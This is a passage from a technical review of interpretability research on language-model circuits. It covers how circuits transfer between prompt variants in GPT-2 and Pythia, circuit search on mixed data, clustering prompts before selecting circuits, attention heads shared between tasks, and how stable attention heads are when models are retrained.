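A model's mechanism quite possibly depends on the form of a task but not on how common its words are. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, but finding the eighth item in a list may not take the same steps as finding the first, and a prompt with three names adds a candidate that the model has to rule out. The repeated-sequence task, the closest to Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, transferred both ways in all nine pairs.

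The standards also differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues count right answers and mostly average over all the other bands, while Rai and colleagues use the logit difference and judge each direction separately. A circuit can lose a fifth of its logit difference and still get every answer right, and it can do well on average while failing in one direction.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rare words. Circuits in this model averaged 88% on their own bands, so these results would probably count as one-way transfer by the stricter test.

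Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. The rare-word circuits are larger, with 3.2% of the model's connections in the rarer of the two bands and 2.5% in the most common band, and they contain most of what the common-word circuits use. When they repeated the experiment on subject–verb agreement, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This suggests that one-way transfer can arise when two circuits capture the same mechanism but one is less complete. This could also explain some of the 86 one-way pairs, since a fixed budget of 5% may cover one variant's mechanism better than another's.

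Neither study rules out finer differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues either kept or removed each connection at all token positions together, so the transfer test could not detect whether two bands use the same connection at different positions.

### The results in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small accounts for only ten of the 136 pairs because it could not do addition or the box task well enough. All three repeated-sequence pairs transferred in both directions. Of the seven IOI pairs, six transferred in only one direction and one in neither.

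The published scores suggest that many of these failures reflect poor circuits. The table compares each variant's own circuit with the circuit found on prompts that name the subject first, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to":

| Test prompts | Faithfulness of their own circuit | Faithfulness of the subject-first circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient named first | 0.59 | 0.55 |
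| Both orders mixed | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Extra sentence | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Passive wording | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Three names | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| "Person X" labels | 0.83 | 0.77 |

On four of the six variants, the subject-first circuit scores higher than the circuit found on that variant. If the search always found the best circuit of its size, this could happen only through sampling noise. So when another circuit scores lower on subject-first prompts, it may simply be because its search missed useful connections.

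Ordinary names and "Person X" labels are the pair of data sets between which circuits transfer poorly in both directions. The names circuit scored 0.56 on labels and the labels circuit scored 0.60 on names, each well below the circuit found on that data set. But the subject-first circuit nearly matched the labels circuit on labels, even though the search that found it used no labels, so one circuit can cover most of both data sets.

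Rai and colleagues repeated several of these comparisons with exact patching of each connection. Names and labels still failed to transfer in either direction (0.62 against 0.90, and 0.65 against 0.94), so there is probably some real difference between them. But the extra-sentence variant, which had transferred in only one direction, now transferred in both, so at least one of the six one-way results depends on the scoring method.

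### When the prompts contain two tasks

A mixture of prompts creates a different problem, because a search can combine two mechanisms in one faithful circuit, as it did with addition and boxes in a Llama model. The effect is just as clear in GPT-2 small with IOI and repeated sequences:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on IOI | Faithfulness on repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.63 | 0.24 |
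| Repeated sequences | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| An even mixture | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The mixed circuit is no larger than the others. Of its connections, 27% appear in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit and 2% in neither. It therefore contains about 66% of the IOI circuit and performs just as well on IOI, so a third of the IOI circuit was dispensable or replaceable. Exact patching gave the same pattern.

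IOI performance recovered to 88% of the dedicated circuit's once IOI prompts made up 30% of the mixture. A data set with a large minority of unusual prompts could therefore produce a circuit that covers both the usual and the unusual prompts, and its faithfulness score would not show this.

The effect was less consistent with the gradient scores from plain EAP. In the Llama model, a circuit found on an even mixture of addition and boxes scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on boxes. Mixing data sets can hide a second mechanism or cause one to be left out of the circuit.

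### Grouping prompts before selecting

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts first and then running an ordinary search on each group. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt, without averaging.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of connections that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis.
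4. Group similar prompts with *k*-means clustering.
5. Select one circuit for each group and test it on every held-out prompt.

The method sorted a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts for GPT-2 small, with three variants of each, into seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Circuits from the sequence groups did well on sequences and scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, while circuits from the IOI groups did the reverse. Circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both tasks.

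The method was less successful within a task. For the seven pairs of variants that transfer in neither direction, it put most prompts from the two variants into separate groups. In four of the seven, the circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups also gave some separation between variants in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the method's groups were not consistently better than random ones.

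Grouping can also separate prompts by wording. Names and "Person X" labels produce different activations from the first layer on, so their scores could fall into separate groups even if the model uses one mechanism for both. The researchers set the number of groups within a task to the known number of variants, which nobody would know for an unsorted data set. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

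The same idea is simpler to apply to heads. In a 32-head model, exact patching gives 32 scores per prompt, so a researcher could cluster the prompts without gradient estimates or compression. Even plotting the top few heads' scores across prompts would reveal a head that matters a lot for a fifth of the prompts and not at all for the rest. Averaging its scores over all prompts could put that head below the cut-off.

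### Heads shared between tasks

Different tasks can share many heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared GPT-2 Medium's circuits for IOI and for naming an object's colour, and found that they share about 78% of their attention heads, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. If each circuit contained a tenth of the model's 384 heads, two randomly chosen circuits would share about 10% of their heads, so 78% would be far above chance.

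The comparison used only one search per task and no statistical controls, but it also included an intervention, which gave better evidence of a shared role than overlap does. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) describes how Merullo and colleagues took IOI heads that suppress the wrong name and modified them to suppress the wrong colour, which improved the colour circuit.

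Lan and colleagues themselves looked for heads that GPT-2 small uses to continue numerals, number words and months. One prompt gives the birth months of three people as February, March and April, then breaks off just before a fourth person's. The corrupted prompts replace the months or numbers with randomly chosen ones of the same kind and leave everything else alone. The researchers removed components one at a time, sweeping from the last layer to the first and back, as long as the circuit kept 80% of the full model's logit difference. The table shows how much performance fell when they removed a single head from the combined circuit:

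| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| L1H5 | 28% | 19% | No figure |
| L4H4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| L7H11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| L9H1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

L1H5 attends from numbers to other numbers and from months to other months, whatever their order. L4H4 does so mainly when the items are in sequence. L7H11 passes this information to the last token, and L9H1 attends to the most recent item and raises the score of the next one. The MLP in layer 9 seems to be the main component that finds the next item, since removing it reduces performance by more than 90%.

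L0H1 has the largest effect in two of the three tasks but no role in this explanation. It is also one of the IOI circuit's duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. The prompts repeat words such as "born in" in every sentence, so L0H1 may help the model follow the template. Alternatively, later layers might depend on its output for almost any text. Removing random layer-0 heads from the same circuit would help distinguish these possibilities.

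L1H5 is a weaker example of a shared head. It attends from month to month, but without a figure for months there is no evidence that the months task depends on it. All three tasks also use the same sentence templates, which could make their circuits look more alike than they would with varied wording.

Attention heads selected for sequence tasks may also be used for other kinds of problem. In Llama 2 7B, Lan and colleagues removed the heads they had selected for each sequence task and tested the model on two-digit arithmetic. It got at least 98% of additions and 92% of subtractions wrong, compared with 33% and 20% after removing random heads.

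Circuits that different researchers found in GPT-2 small also share some heads. The 26-head IOI circuit and the seven-head year-comparison circuit share L5H5 and L6H9. Random sets of those sizes would share 1.3 heads on average and at least two heads 37% of the time, so sharing two is unremarkable. It is more interesting that both are induction heads, since both tasks involve finding information from earlier in the prompt. L9H1 appears in both the year-comparison circuit and the sequence circuits, and all of these tasks involve ordered items.

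Chance overlap matters even more when the sets of selected heads are large, as they were in layer 0 of the SQL model. The earlier comparison of circuits for six tasks also showed that components found in every circuit may do nothing specific to any one task.

### Retraining the model

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained more than 1,200 models to find out whether the same kinds of head appear each time a model is trained. They used models with two, four or eight layers and eight or 16 heads per layer, with and without MLPs, and trained each version from 50 random starting points. They also trained ten models the size of GPT-2 small.

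To match heads between models, they compared attention weights on 100 prompts. For head $h$ in one model, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of another model, then averaged over all the others:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\ \max_{h'}\ \bar{s}_n(h, h')$$

$N$ is the number of trained models, and $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$. The similarity $\bar{s}_n$ is the cosine between the two heads' attention weights, averaged over prompts. It is 1 if the patterns have the same shape. Taking the best match is needed because head numbers are arbitrary.

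Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average stability score was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Allowing heads to match across layers raised the scores slightly but did not change the pattern. Stability also fell as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so a score from short prompts may overstate how similar two heads are.

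Part of this pattern could come from the way the measure works. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled each other more within a single model, and good matches are easy to find in a layer where many heads look alike. If six of a layer's eight heads attend mostly to the first token, each of them will have a near-perfect match in any retrained model with even one such head, because several heads can match the same one. A high score therefore doesn't mean that training reproduced each head individually.

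Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at each training step, made heads more stable. Bali and colleagues compared the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update. AdamW clearly improved stability in models with eight or 12 layers and in all the models without MLPs, while barely changing how well they predicted text. In two- and four-layer models with MLPs, it helped only a little. The researchers had noticed that layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, and they suggest that weight decay helps by keeping those weights from growing too large.

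In deeper layers, removing an unstable head tended to harm the model's general predictions more than removing a stable head from the same layer, but the correlations were small and noisy. If they replicate, the heads in these layers that are most likely to be selected for a circuit would also be among the hardest to find again in a retrained model.

None of this measures whether a task depends on the same heads after retraining. The six copies of a 51-million-parameter model described earlier suggest that it may not, since the selected retrieval heads were in layer 0 in only one of them. All six may well have had layer-0 heads with similar attention patterns, since the first layer is so stable by Bali and colleagues' measure, but a model can contain the same kind of head without using it for the same task.

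This could be tested directly in the two-layer models, because Bali and colleagues published the weights of all their models, including 50 copies of each two-layer version. The test would run the same head search on repeated sequences in every copy, match the selected heads by their attention patterns, and count how often the search finds a previous-token head in layer 0 and an induction head in layer 1.
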